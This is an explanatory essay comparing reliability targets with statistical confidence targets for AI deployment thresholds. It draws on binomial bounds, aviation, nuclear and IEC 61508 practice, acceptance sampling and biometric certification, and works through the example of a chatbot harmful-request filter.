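# Reliability Targets and Confidence Targets in AI Deployment Thresholds

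## What the two kinds of target require

A deployment threshold is a limit that a developer or regulator sets in advance to decide whether an AI system may go into use or needs more protection first. A limit on the system's failure rate can take two forms. A reliability target requires the failure rate to be below the limit but does not specify how sure anyone must be that it is. A confidence target requires the developer to show, at a stated level of confidence such as 95%, that the rate is below the limit. Engineers in older industries have used both for decades and sometimes treat them as the same. The difference matters because the same test results can meet a reliability target but fail to meet a confidence target.

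### One test, two verdicts

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests, and requires it to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Testers send the filter 5,000 harmful requests, picked at random from the kind it will receive in use, and 2 get through.

The filter's failure rate is the long-run fraction of harmful requests that it misses. Engineers call a per-use rate like this the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when someone calls on it once. Nobody can observe the rate directly. Its point estimate, the single rate that best fits the test results, is misses divided by tests, which is 2/5,000 or 0.0004.

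A more careful guess averages over all the rates the filter might have, weighting each by how likely an assessor thinks it is. The result is the expected failure probability. It depends on a prior, meaning the assessor's opinion before the test. Under a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset, *k* misses in *n* tests give an average of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is 3/5,002, or 0.0006. The average has a practical meaning, which Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, set out for safety-critical software: it equals the chance that the system fails on the next randomly chosen demand. If *f*(*p*) is the assessor's belief about the rate *p*, then

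$$P(\text{failure on the next demand}) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp$$

Both 0.0004 and 0.0006 are below 0.001, so the filter passes a reliability target whichever figure the company uses.

A confidence target needs a different figure, the upper confidence bound. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of machine-learning systems, defines it as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors seen. "Consistent" has an exact sense here. Take some candidate rate and work out how often a filter with that rate would do as well as this one did, with 2 misses or fewer in 5,000. A filter that really missed 1 in 1,000 would manage it about 12.5% of the time, which is hardly a freak result. At higher candidate rates so good a score becomes rarer, and the 95% bound is the rate *u* at which its probability has dropped to 5%:

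$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{5000}{i}u^i(1-u)^{5000-i}=0.05$$

The solution, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is about 0.00126. This is above 0.001, so the filter fails. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) shows how to calculate the bound with a single spreadsheet function.

It doesn't take much to change the verdict:

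| Misses in 5,000 | Point estimate | Expected failure probability | 95% upper bound | Reliability target | Confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.00095 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.00126 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.00155 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 0.0008 | just under 0.0010 | 0.00183 | pass | fail |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.00210 | fail | fail |

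Between two and four misses, everything depends on which kind of target the company wrote down.

The two targets also lead to different mistakes. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which should fail, would pass the reliability target in about 44% of such tests and the confidence target in only 4%. Quality inspectors call this chance of passing a bad product the consumer's risk. The chance of rejecting a good product is the producer's risk, and it is higher under the confidence target. A filter with a true miss rate of 4 in 10,000 would fail the reliability target about 5% of the time and the confidence target about 59% of the time.

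Researchers have already built such confidence targets for AI. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies filters much like the one above, in which a general-purpose language model decides whether to block each request. Its procedure keeps a version of the filter's instructions only if the upper bound on the missed-attack rate is at or below the limit. Of the versions that pass, it chooses the one that lets the most harmless traffic through, and if none pass, it returns nothing. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to control software that a buyer can run but can't look inside. That paper uses the confidence level to handle the uncertainty from limited testing and the limit to express how much failure the buyer will tolerate.

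The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of confidence level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a much looser bound than Clopper–Pearson. For 2 misses in 5,000, the Hoeffding bound is about 0.0177, fourteen times the Clopper–Pearson figure. If a rule required "95% confidence" without naming the method, the same test results could pass under one formula and fail under the other.

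### Not knowing when, and not knowing how often

In the example, the company doesn't know the miss rate or which requests will slip through. Even if it knew that the rate was exactly 0.0004, it still couldn't say which ones would.

Engineers call uncertainty about when a failure will happen aleatory, and uncertainty about the failure rate epistemic. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the person studying it. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If those four numbers are known, the probability of failure is 0.00267. But engineers have usually estimated them from limited data, in which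 case 0.00267 is only one of many values the failure probability might have.

The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a modelling decision. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. The filters that Jawad and colleagues study, for example, are deterministic, so the same request always gets the same answer, and chance enters only through which requests arrive. Bloomfield and colleagues recall software experts who once took determinism as proof that reliability figures for programs were meaningless, since a program that fails on some input will always fail on it. The accepted answer is that nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will turn up.

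A miss rate therefore depends on both the filter and the requests it receives. If attackers change their methods, the rate can change even though the filter stays the same. The bound of 0.00126 accounts for random variation in which 5,000 requests were picked for the test, but not for systematic differences between test requests and real ones.

A reliability target limits how often failures happen, and a confidence target adds a limit on the risk that the assessor is wrong about that frequency. Scholz noticed that a confidence target involves two probabilities, the risk in future operations and the risk that the data have misled whoever computed the bound. He asked how anyone should balance them, and in 2007 he knew of no research that had addressed the question.

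### What "95% confidence" means

The word "confidence" has two technical meanings, and the figure of 95% means something different under each.

In frequentist statistics, where probability means long-run frequency, a confidence level describes a procedure. If someone tested the filter many times, with 5,000 fresh requests each time, and computed a new bound after each test, the bounds would vary, but at least 95% of them would be at or above the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that the particular bound of 0.00126 covers the true rate, because that bound either covers it or doesn't.

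A Bayesian statistician treats probability as degree of belief, and so can say how probable it is, given this test, that this filter meets the limit. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor who sees 2 misses in 5,000 should be about 87.5% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That falls short of 95%, so the filter fails here too. However, the result depends on the prior. Suppose that, in the assessor's experience, nine in ten such filters miss 12 in 10,000 and the tenth misses 4 in 10,000. The same test would then leave the assessor only about 40% sure that this filter meets the limit.

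It is very easy to mistake the frequentist meaning for the Bayesian one. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) calls this mistake the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and illustrates it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure gives the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity. Otherwise it gives an empty interval. The procedure is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But each interval is obviously certain to contain the average or certain not to, so 50% is never the probability that it does. When asked whether the true value lies between the computed limits with the stated probability, Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative".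 He recommended acting as if the value were inside the limits, a policy that keeps errors rare over many uses.

Few users understand this. The psychologist Rink Hoekstra reported, in a letter that Gelman (2014) published in *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, that researchers understood confidence intervals almost as poorly as students who had never taken a course in statistical inference. This is partly because the wrong interpretation sounds like common sense. A contributor to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* describes colleagues who insist that if 95% of intervals contain the true value, there must be a 95% chance that theirs does.

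Under the uniform prior, the rate below which a Bayesian assessor places 95% of their belief is also about 0.00126, the same as the frequentist bound to three significant figures. This match makes the misreading harder to notice, because someone who misreads the bound in this example gets the right number by accident. They will keep getting it until they meet a case with good reason to start from a different prior.

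The slip also appears in writing on AI certification. *Bounding the Black Box* describes the remaining 5% as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. Before anyone runs the test, 5% is an upper limit on the probability that the procedure will certify a threshold below the true failure rate. But a regulator holding a finished certificate could easily read it as the chance that this particular certificate is wrong, which no frequentist method provides. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, explicitly use "confidence" to mean degree of belief throughout. A requirement of 95% confidence can therefore mean different things in two safety documents.

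### What a threshold can limit

The filter's limit applies to the performance of a safeguard. Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published apply to something else.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk, but crossing it doesn't by itself forbid release.

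A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant that exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled kind, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to carry a decision. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then to steer mainly by capability. (They also discuss thresholds on computing power, such as the EU AI Act's line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training, which they regard as a first filter for finding models that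 deserve a closer look.)

A model's capabilities determine whether it needs a filter, and the miss rate measures how well the filter works. The risk depends on both, and on how many people try to do harm. If attackers send a million requests, a filter with a miss rate of 0.0004 lets 400 through, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the model can help the attackers do.

The choice between reliability and confidence targets comes up for capability, safeguards and risk, but only safeguard performance is regularly measured in clear counts, such as 2 in 5,000. The evidence on capability is messier. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but the company added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would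 like. For risk, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives figures for severity (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident), but its rule for accepting leftover risk gives no figure for likelihood and no confidence level.

### Four positions and three disputes

Writers on these rules hold four main positions. Some would limit only the failure rate, as engineers do with safety integrity levels, which are bands of permitted failure probability. Others would require statistical confidence that the system meets the limit. A third group wants assessors to judge their confidence in the whole safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, and to account for the chance that its premises are wrong. AI developers have mostly preferred to write thresholds in words and leave the final decision to judgement. These groups disagree about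 whether doubt can be included in a single number, how much confidence testing can provide, and who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

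## The case for limiting the failure rate alone

The basic argument for a reliability target is that failures hurt people, while an assessor's doubts about the failure rate don't. If a society can specify how often it will tolerate a given kind of accident, engineers can calculate from that the failure rate each machine may have, and the rule for releasing the machine doesn't need a confidence target as well. People who hold this view account for doubt either in the estimate, which rises when the evidence is thin, or in the limit, which a cautious regulator sets lower.

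### From tolerable accidents to a failure rate

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from working backwards in this way. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems. That left an allowance of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share:

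$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight-hour}$$

The tenth was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure, reasoning that aircraft designed to meet it and other safety rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Less serious failures have looser limits. For a failure that might kill a few passengers, the limit is about one in 10 million flight-hours.

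IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, sorts permitted failure rates into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2000) lists them in Part 7 of the standard:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |
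| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |

The demand column applies to systems that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-off. The hourly column applies to systems in frequent or constant use.

To see how a plant owner gets from a tolerable accident to a SIL, take a chemical vessel (the figures are invented) in which the pressure runs out of control once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. If the vessel bursts, it will probably kill someone, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 100,000 years. A relief valve deals with all but 1 in 100 of the runaways. That leaves one burst every 500 years, which is 200 times too many, so an automatic shut-off has to make up the difference. Its probability of failure on demand can be at most

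$$\frac{10^{-5}}{0.2\times 0.01}=0.005$$

which puts it in SIL 2. Without the relief valve, the shut-off would have to achieve 0.00005, which is SIL 4. IEC (2010) includes a fuller version of this method, called layer of protection analysis, in Part 5 of the standard.

The owner can then divide the 0.005 again. The shut-off needs a sensor, a small computer and a valve, and fails if any of them does. The designer might allow the sensor 0.001, the computer 0.0005 and the valve 0.0035, and let a different supplier build each part.

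This works because average failure probabilities add up. Adding the parts' 95% upper bounds doesn't generally give a 95% bound for the whole. If the three parts each go through the same length of test without a failure, for example, an assessor who started from uniform priors would be about 99.4% sure that the true total lies below the sum of those bounds. A requirement of 95% confidence in the whole therefore doesn't translate into 95% for each part. The right figure for a part depends on how many others there are and how much testing each has had. Being able to add plain rates is a serious practical advantage for anyone who has to write contracts with suppliers.

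This arithmetic assumes that the two events are independent. If whatever raises the pressure also jams the relief valve, multiplying 0.2 by 0.01 gives a figure that is far too low. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire or a burst tyre that could disable two systems at once.

Rates also put different hazards on one scale. US space regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues recount that the regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) similarly argues that, for advanced reactors, an overall measure of risk could support rules that apply to any reactor technology.

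A common scale makes disagreement about where to draw the line visible, even though it doesn't resolve it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Two regulators who both called a risk "low" could differ by the same factor of 100,000 without anyone noticing.

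### How regulators use the average

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers the clearest example of a regulator judging safety by an average. Its *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* explains how the owner of a licensed reactor can use risk estimates to justify changing the plant or how it runs. The two main measures are the frequency of core damage, with a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

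The NRC will consider a change that adds less than one in a million to a plant's yearly core-damage frequency without asking for the plant's total. If the change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must give reasonable grounds for thinking the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC doesn't normally consider larger increases.

All these frequencies are uncertain because they come from a plant model with many uncertain failure rates. Analysts give each rate a probability distribution and run these distributions through the model to get a distribution for the frequency of core damage. The NRC then compares the mean of that distribution with the guideline and doesn't ask for a 95% upper bound at this step. The mean partly accounts for uncertainty, since a small chance of a very high rate raises it, and the NRC considers the mean adequate for handling uncertainty about the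 model's inputs.

However, the NRC doesn't think the mean can account for every kind of uncertainty. The model may be wrong or incomplete. For example, analysts have no method for calculating how a badly run organisation affects the risk of an accident. Owners must therefore show that other reasonable assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion, and explain why any omissions don't matter. The NRC wants more detail the closer an estimate comes to the guideline, and it describes the boundaries as deliberately blurry. It also requires several layers of protection, partly to guard against unforeseen failures.

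The FAA also has rules besides its numerical limit. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to the average failure rate, which is the expected number of failures over the life of all aircraft of a type divided by their total flying hours. The FAA doesn't insist on precision and may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. But no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and a design with a good calculated figure still doesn't comply if experience shows that the failure can happen. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault and a second failure have a combined probability of one in a billion. The design doesn't comply, because the hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present and the FAA allows 1 in 1,000.

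So the two best-known users of rate limits don't rely on the rate alone. Their additional rules concern the design of the machine and the quality of the analysis. Someone who favours a plain rate limit can accept all the rules described here, since none requires a stated level of statistical confidence. But they can't cite aviation's safety record as evidence that a rate limit is enough by itself, because the FAA has never used one by itself.

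### Rate limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues want to apply limits of this kind to the most capable AI models. Under a typical limit, a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms because, as they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

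Their main argument is that risk thresholds concern harm, which is what the public cares about. A limit on a model's capabilities may restrict something harmless. Capability limits for hacking and biology may also accidentally allow very different amounts of risk, whereas a company that measures both risks in expected deaths or dollars can hold them to the same standard. A company that has written down its risk limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

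The proposal doesn't specify the amounts. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon, but only as an example of the sort of risk a company might accept by releasing a model. They say a regulator could choose a real figure by copying another industry's, weighing costs against benefits, or looking at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, whose benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework doesn't specify the likelihood either.

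The filter from the first section shows what filling in the blanks would involve. Suppose that people trying to cause a disaster send a chatbot 1,000 requests a year, that 1 in 100 of the answers they get leads to a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and that the public will tolerate one such disaster in 100 years. If *p* is the filter's miss rate, then

$$1{,}000\times p\times 0.01\le 0.01,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\le 0.001$$

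This is the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the company chose, and here it follows from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, as the shut-off's limit did.

The weak points are two invented figures, the 1,000 requests and the 1 in 100 answers that lead to disaster. If 1 in 10 of the answers led to disaster, the filter could miss only 1 request in 10,000. Attackers can also change the number of requests, a problem that doesn't arise with a chemical vessel. If each new wording had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 wordings would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

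Such quantities are hard to estimate, so Koessler and colleagues advise basing decisions mainly on capability. When they wrote in 2024, there were few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, to make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

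Under this scheme, a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. To set a capability limit, the company would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk exceeds that amount.

Supporters of limiting the failure rate alone account for uncertainty by building a margin of safety into the limit, with a larger margin for severe or irreversible harms. Regulators in other fields already tighten limits as the stakes rise. Under Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A margin is attractive because it keeps the rule to one number. But whoever chooses the margin has to guess how wrong future estimates will be, and the same margin applies to a company that has run 100 tests and one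 that has run 100,000. The second company benefits from its extra testing only if the estimate reflects the amount of evidence, as the NRC's mean is supposed to.

### Confidence levels inside IEC 61508

IEC 61508 contains several confidence levels, even though it defines its safety integrity levels by average failure probability and so ought to be the best example of a standard that can do without them. For some systems it hardly uses failure rates at all.

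The first confidence level concerns hardware. Part 2 of the standard requires at least 70% confidence in the failure data used in the calculation. Suppose a type of valve has failed dangerously twice in 10 million hours of use. The point estimate is 0.2 failures per million hours, the 70% upper bound is 0.36, and the 95% upper bound is 0.63. Data suppliers have adapted to this practice. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook 2010 Edition*, a Norwegian collection of reliability data for topside and subsea equipment, has a section of "upper 70% values".

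Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that the 70% applies to an input, and that the designer still adds up the parts and compares the total with the SIL band. The requirement stops people from using overly optimistic failure rates in the sum. *Back to Basics Failure Rates*, from the certification company exida, stresses this danger and argues that good calculations and software can't make up for failure rates that nobody can justify. The 70% figure is also a mild correction. With a uniform prior, the valve's expected failure rate is 0.3 per million hours, not far below the 0.36, so for hardware the standard comes close to using a slightly cautious average.

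The second set of confidence levels is harder to explain in this way. Part 7 has an annex on software that someone has already written and used elsewhere, such as an operating system or a compiler. It tabulates how many demands the software must have handled without a failure to qualify for each SIL:

| SIL | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
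| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 300 | 460 |

The figures come from the formula *n* = −ln(*α*)/*p*, where *p* is the failure probability to rule out and 1 − *α* is the confidence level. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. One might expect that to be enough for SIL 3, whose band runs from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. The table asks for 30,000, because it uses the strict end of each band. (The same annex has a column for systems in continuous use, where 95% confidence in SIL 4 takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure.)

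This is a demanding confidence target. Software that has handled 30,000 demands without a failure qualifies for SIL 3 under the table, but an assessor who started from a uniform prior and took the average would put its failure probability at about 0.00003, which is in the SIL 4 band. For the chatbot filter, with 2 misses in 5,000 requests, the same method gives an expected failure probability of 0.0006. That would fall in the SIL 3 band if one applied the demand column to a system in such heavy use. Under the table, the filter wouldn't qualify for any level, because the table assumes that no failures have occurred.

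A defender can point out that the annex is optional. IEC calls it initial guidance and warns that only people competent in statistics should use it. The annex also has strict conditions, including that past demands resemble future ones and that someone would have noticed any failures. Asking more of old software is sensible too, because a buyer who doesn't know how a program was written has little to go on except its record. But then the amount of assurance a buyer needs depends on what other evidence there is, and a limit on the failure rate alone can't express that.

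The standard takes a third approach for newly written software. It classes all software failures as systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in specification or design and not from wear, and it controls them mainly through how people develop the program. Higher SILs require more demanding practices. IEC describes dozens of these practices in Part 7, such as dividing a program into small modules, using programming languages that catch certain errors automatically, and writing several versions of the same program separately to compare their outputs. A team can follow all the practices for SIL 3 without estimating how often its software fails.

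The usual defence is that engineers can count how often valves have worn out but have no such record for design mistakes in a new program, and testing can't establish the very low failure rates that the higher levels require. Good practice is then the best protection available. The FAA takes a similar approach. It uses numbers for failures that statistics can handle and relies on "development assurance" for design mistakes. This is a planned process meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors, though the FAA attaches no percentage to that confidence.

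This is a reasonable way to build software, but it doesn't justify the SIL 3 label. Critics call the reasoning circular because the software counts as SIL 3 if its developers followed the practices the standard prescribes for SIL 3. Nobody has to show that those practices lead to fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. The standard's annex on existing software calculates a failure rate, so defenders can't argue that software has none to measure.

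The same SIL can therefore represent different amounts of assurance. For a hardware part, it is based on failure data taken at 70% confidence or more. For old software, it may be based on a record that supports the claim at 95% or 99% confidence, and for new software, on a committee's judgement of which practices are good enough. These differences depend on what evidence engineers can get, and have little to do with how dangerous a failure would be.

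A failure rate may still be a good way to say how safe a system should be. IEC 61508 has kept its bands through two editions, and the allocation method would be hard to replace. The difficulty is deciding whether a particular system has met the limit. An AI developer who adopted the SIL bands would face this difficulty immediately, because a neural network is software and its failures would count as systematic. The developer could follow a list of practices, collect a long record without failures, or estimate an average from tests. Each option leaves a different amount of doubt, and the bands don't help the developer choose between them.

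## The case for requiring statistical confidence in the limit

A limit on the failure rate doesn't specify how much testing a developer must do. Suppose a company sends its filter 100 harmful requests, sees no misses and reports a failure rate of zero, which meets any limit. A filter that misses 1 in 200, five times the permitted 1 in 1,000, would still have about a 61% chance of showing no misses in 100 requests. If compliance depends only on the point estimate, a company with a bad filter is most likely to pass if it tests as little as possible.

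A confidence target takes away that advantage, because a short test gives a high upper bound on the miss rate. With no misses in 100 requests, the 95% bound is about 3 in 100, far above the limit. Unlike a fixed safety margin, the target also rewards long tests. In a test of 5,000 requests, a filter can miss only 1 and still meet the limit at 95% confidence. In a test of 100,000, it can miss 83, an observed rate of 0.00083, which is not much below the limit itself.

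People who argue for confidence targets usually don't object to the limit itself. Schenkelberg (2016), in *The Relationship Between Reliability Goals and Statistical Confidence*, warns against confusing a reliability goal with statistical confidence. He describes the goal as a balance between what customers expect, what is technically possible and what the business wants. His example is a phone with a 99% chance of making and receiving calls in Northern California for two years. A release rule needs a confidence level as well as a goal because the person applying it sees only a sample.

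### Acceptance sampling

Factories worked out how to make such decisions a century ago. Suppose a buyer receives a lot of 10,000 fuses. Testing a fuse destroys it, so the buyer tests only 80, chosen at random. If the number of duds is no more than 2, which is called the acceptance number, the buyer keeps the lot. Otherwise, the buyer sends it back.

Before any fuses arrive, the buyer can work out how this plan will treat lots of different quality. If *n* is the sample size, *c* the acceptance number and *p* the fraction of duds, the chance of accepting a large lot is

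$$P_{\text{accept}}(p)=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this chance against *p*. With 80 fuses and an acceptance number of 2, the buyer accepts about 95% of lots with 1% duds, 23% of lots with 5% duds and 4% of lots with 8% duds. If both sides agree that 1% is good and 8% is bad, the producer's risk is about 5% and the consumer's risk about 4%. Lots with 3% or 4% duds have a substantial chance of either acceptance or rejection.

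In practice the two sides first agree on a good quality, a bad quality and a risk for each, then look for the smallest sample that meets all four figures. Telling 1% from 2% requires a much steeper curve and a much larger sample.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to inspect telephone equipment. They published tables so that inspectors could look up a plan without doing the arithmetic. The US military used similar tables for munitions in the Second World War.

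For a chatbot filter, the lot is all the harmful requests it will receive, and a dud is a request it misses. The same arithmetic applies if the test requests are a random sample of that lot. This condition is much harder to meet with attackers than with fuses.

### How many tests a limit requires

The simplest plan allows no failures. If a filter's true miss rate is *p*, it catches any one request with probability 1 − *p*, and catches *n* independent requests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For confidence *C* that the rate is below *p*, a filter with a rate of exactly *p* must have at most a 1 − *C* chance of such a run:

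$$(1-p)^n\le 1-C$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 2,995 requests at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. When *p* is small, it is almost the same as the formula behind IEC 61508's table for old software. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence needs only about 50% more. Raising confidence therefore takes much less extra testing than tightening the limit this way, at least for a product good enough to pass.

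Many good products aren't. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.0003 is more than three times better than the limit, but it gets through 2,995 requests without a miss only 41% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 58,000. The developer can reduce this producer's risk by running a longer test that allows a few misses. Each of the three plans below gives 95% confidence in the limit:

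| True miss rate | 2,995 tests, no misses allowed | About 6,300 tests, up to 2 misses | About 10,500 tests, up to 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74% pass | 97% pass | over 99% pass |
| 0.0003 | 41% | 71% | 90% |
| 0.0005 | 22% | 39% | 57% |
| 0.001 (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans give the public the same protection at the limit. The extra tests mainly benefit a developer with a good filter, which is a reason to let developers choose the length of the test, provided they choose before it starts.

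The 95% confidence holds only if the rule counts every attempt. A company whose filter is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-request test. If it can retake the test up to twice with new requests, its chance of passing at least once rises to 14%.

Abraham Wald worked out how to look at the results as they arrive without losing this protection. His sequential test, which he developed for the US war effort in 1943, compares two hypotheses after every trial. For the filter, they could be a good rate of 0.0003 and a bad rate of 0.001. The tester keeps a running score of how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one. A miss multiplies the score by 0.001/0.0003, or 3.33, and a catch multiplies it by 0.999/0.9997, which is slightly less than 1. The test ends when the score reaches either of two boundaries:

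$$\text{pass if score}\le\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},\qquad \text{fail if score}\ge\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the producer's risk and *β* the consumer's risk. With *α* at 10% and *β* at 5%, the filter passes after 4,127 requests without a miss, and each miss raises that number by about 1,720. The filter fails immediately if it has three misses in the first 1,900 or so requests. Wald's test takes about 7,300 requests on average if the filter is good and fewer than 5,000 if it is bad, compared with 10,500 for the fixed test with the same two risks. An unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test, so testers usually set a maximum.

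### Fingerprints and injectors

Several industries have rules that state both a limit and a confidence level. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers fingerprint and face readers for devices that let people sign in without a password. At the top certification level for these readers, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by strangers may succeed and fewer than 5 in 100 attempts by the owner may fail. Both limits apply to the upper bound on the error rate at 80% confidence.

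A laboratory recruits 245 test subjects (two fingers of one person can count as two) and compares each subject's five attempts with every other subject's stored fingerprint, which makes 245 × 244 × 5 = 298,900 comparisons. A plain limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 29 false matches. In a simulation by the FIDO Alliance, the confidence requirement reduced the allowed number to 27 at 68% confidence, 23 at 80% and 17 at 95%. The calculation repeatedly redraws the people as well as the comparisons, because one person with an unusual print can cause many false matches, so the 298,900 results aren't independent.

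The Alliance expects manufacturers to respond by building readers that are much better than the limit, so that they still get the certificate if a test is unlucky. The producer's risk therefore has the useful side effect of encouraging better products, because improving the product is often the cheapest way to avoid failing a confidence target.

The rule for deliberate attacks limits the observed success rate but sets no confidence level. Testers try to fool the biometric reader with 14 kinds of fake, such as copied fingerprints and masks, in tests with 15 people. At the top level, the reader passes if no more than 7% of the attempts with each kind succeed. The strict statistics apply to strangers who make no effort to impersonate the owner, and the FIDO Alliance points out that the error rate for these strangers doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. A filter for harmful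 requests faces determined attackers more often than people who make no effort to get past it.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) proposes a stricter standard for the injectors that people carry for severe allergic reactions and other emergencies. It recommends showing with 95% confidence that an injector works 99.999% of the time. Patients may have only one chance to use an injector, and nobody can test it beforehand because each one works only once.

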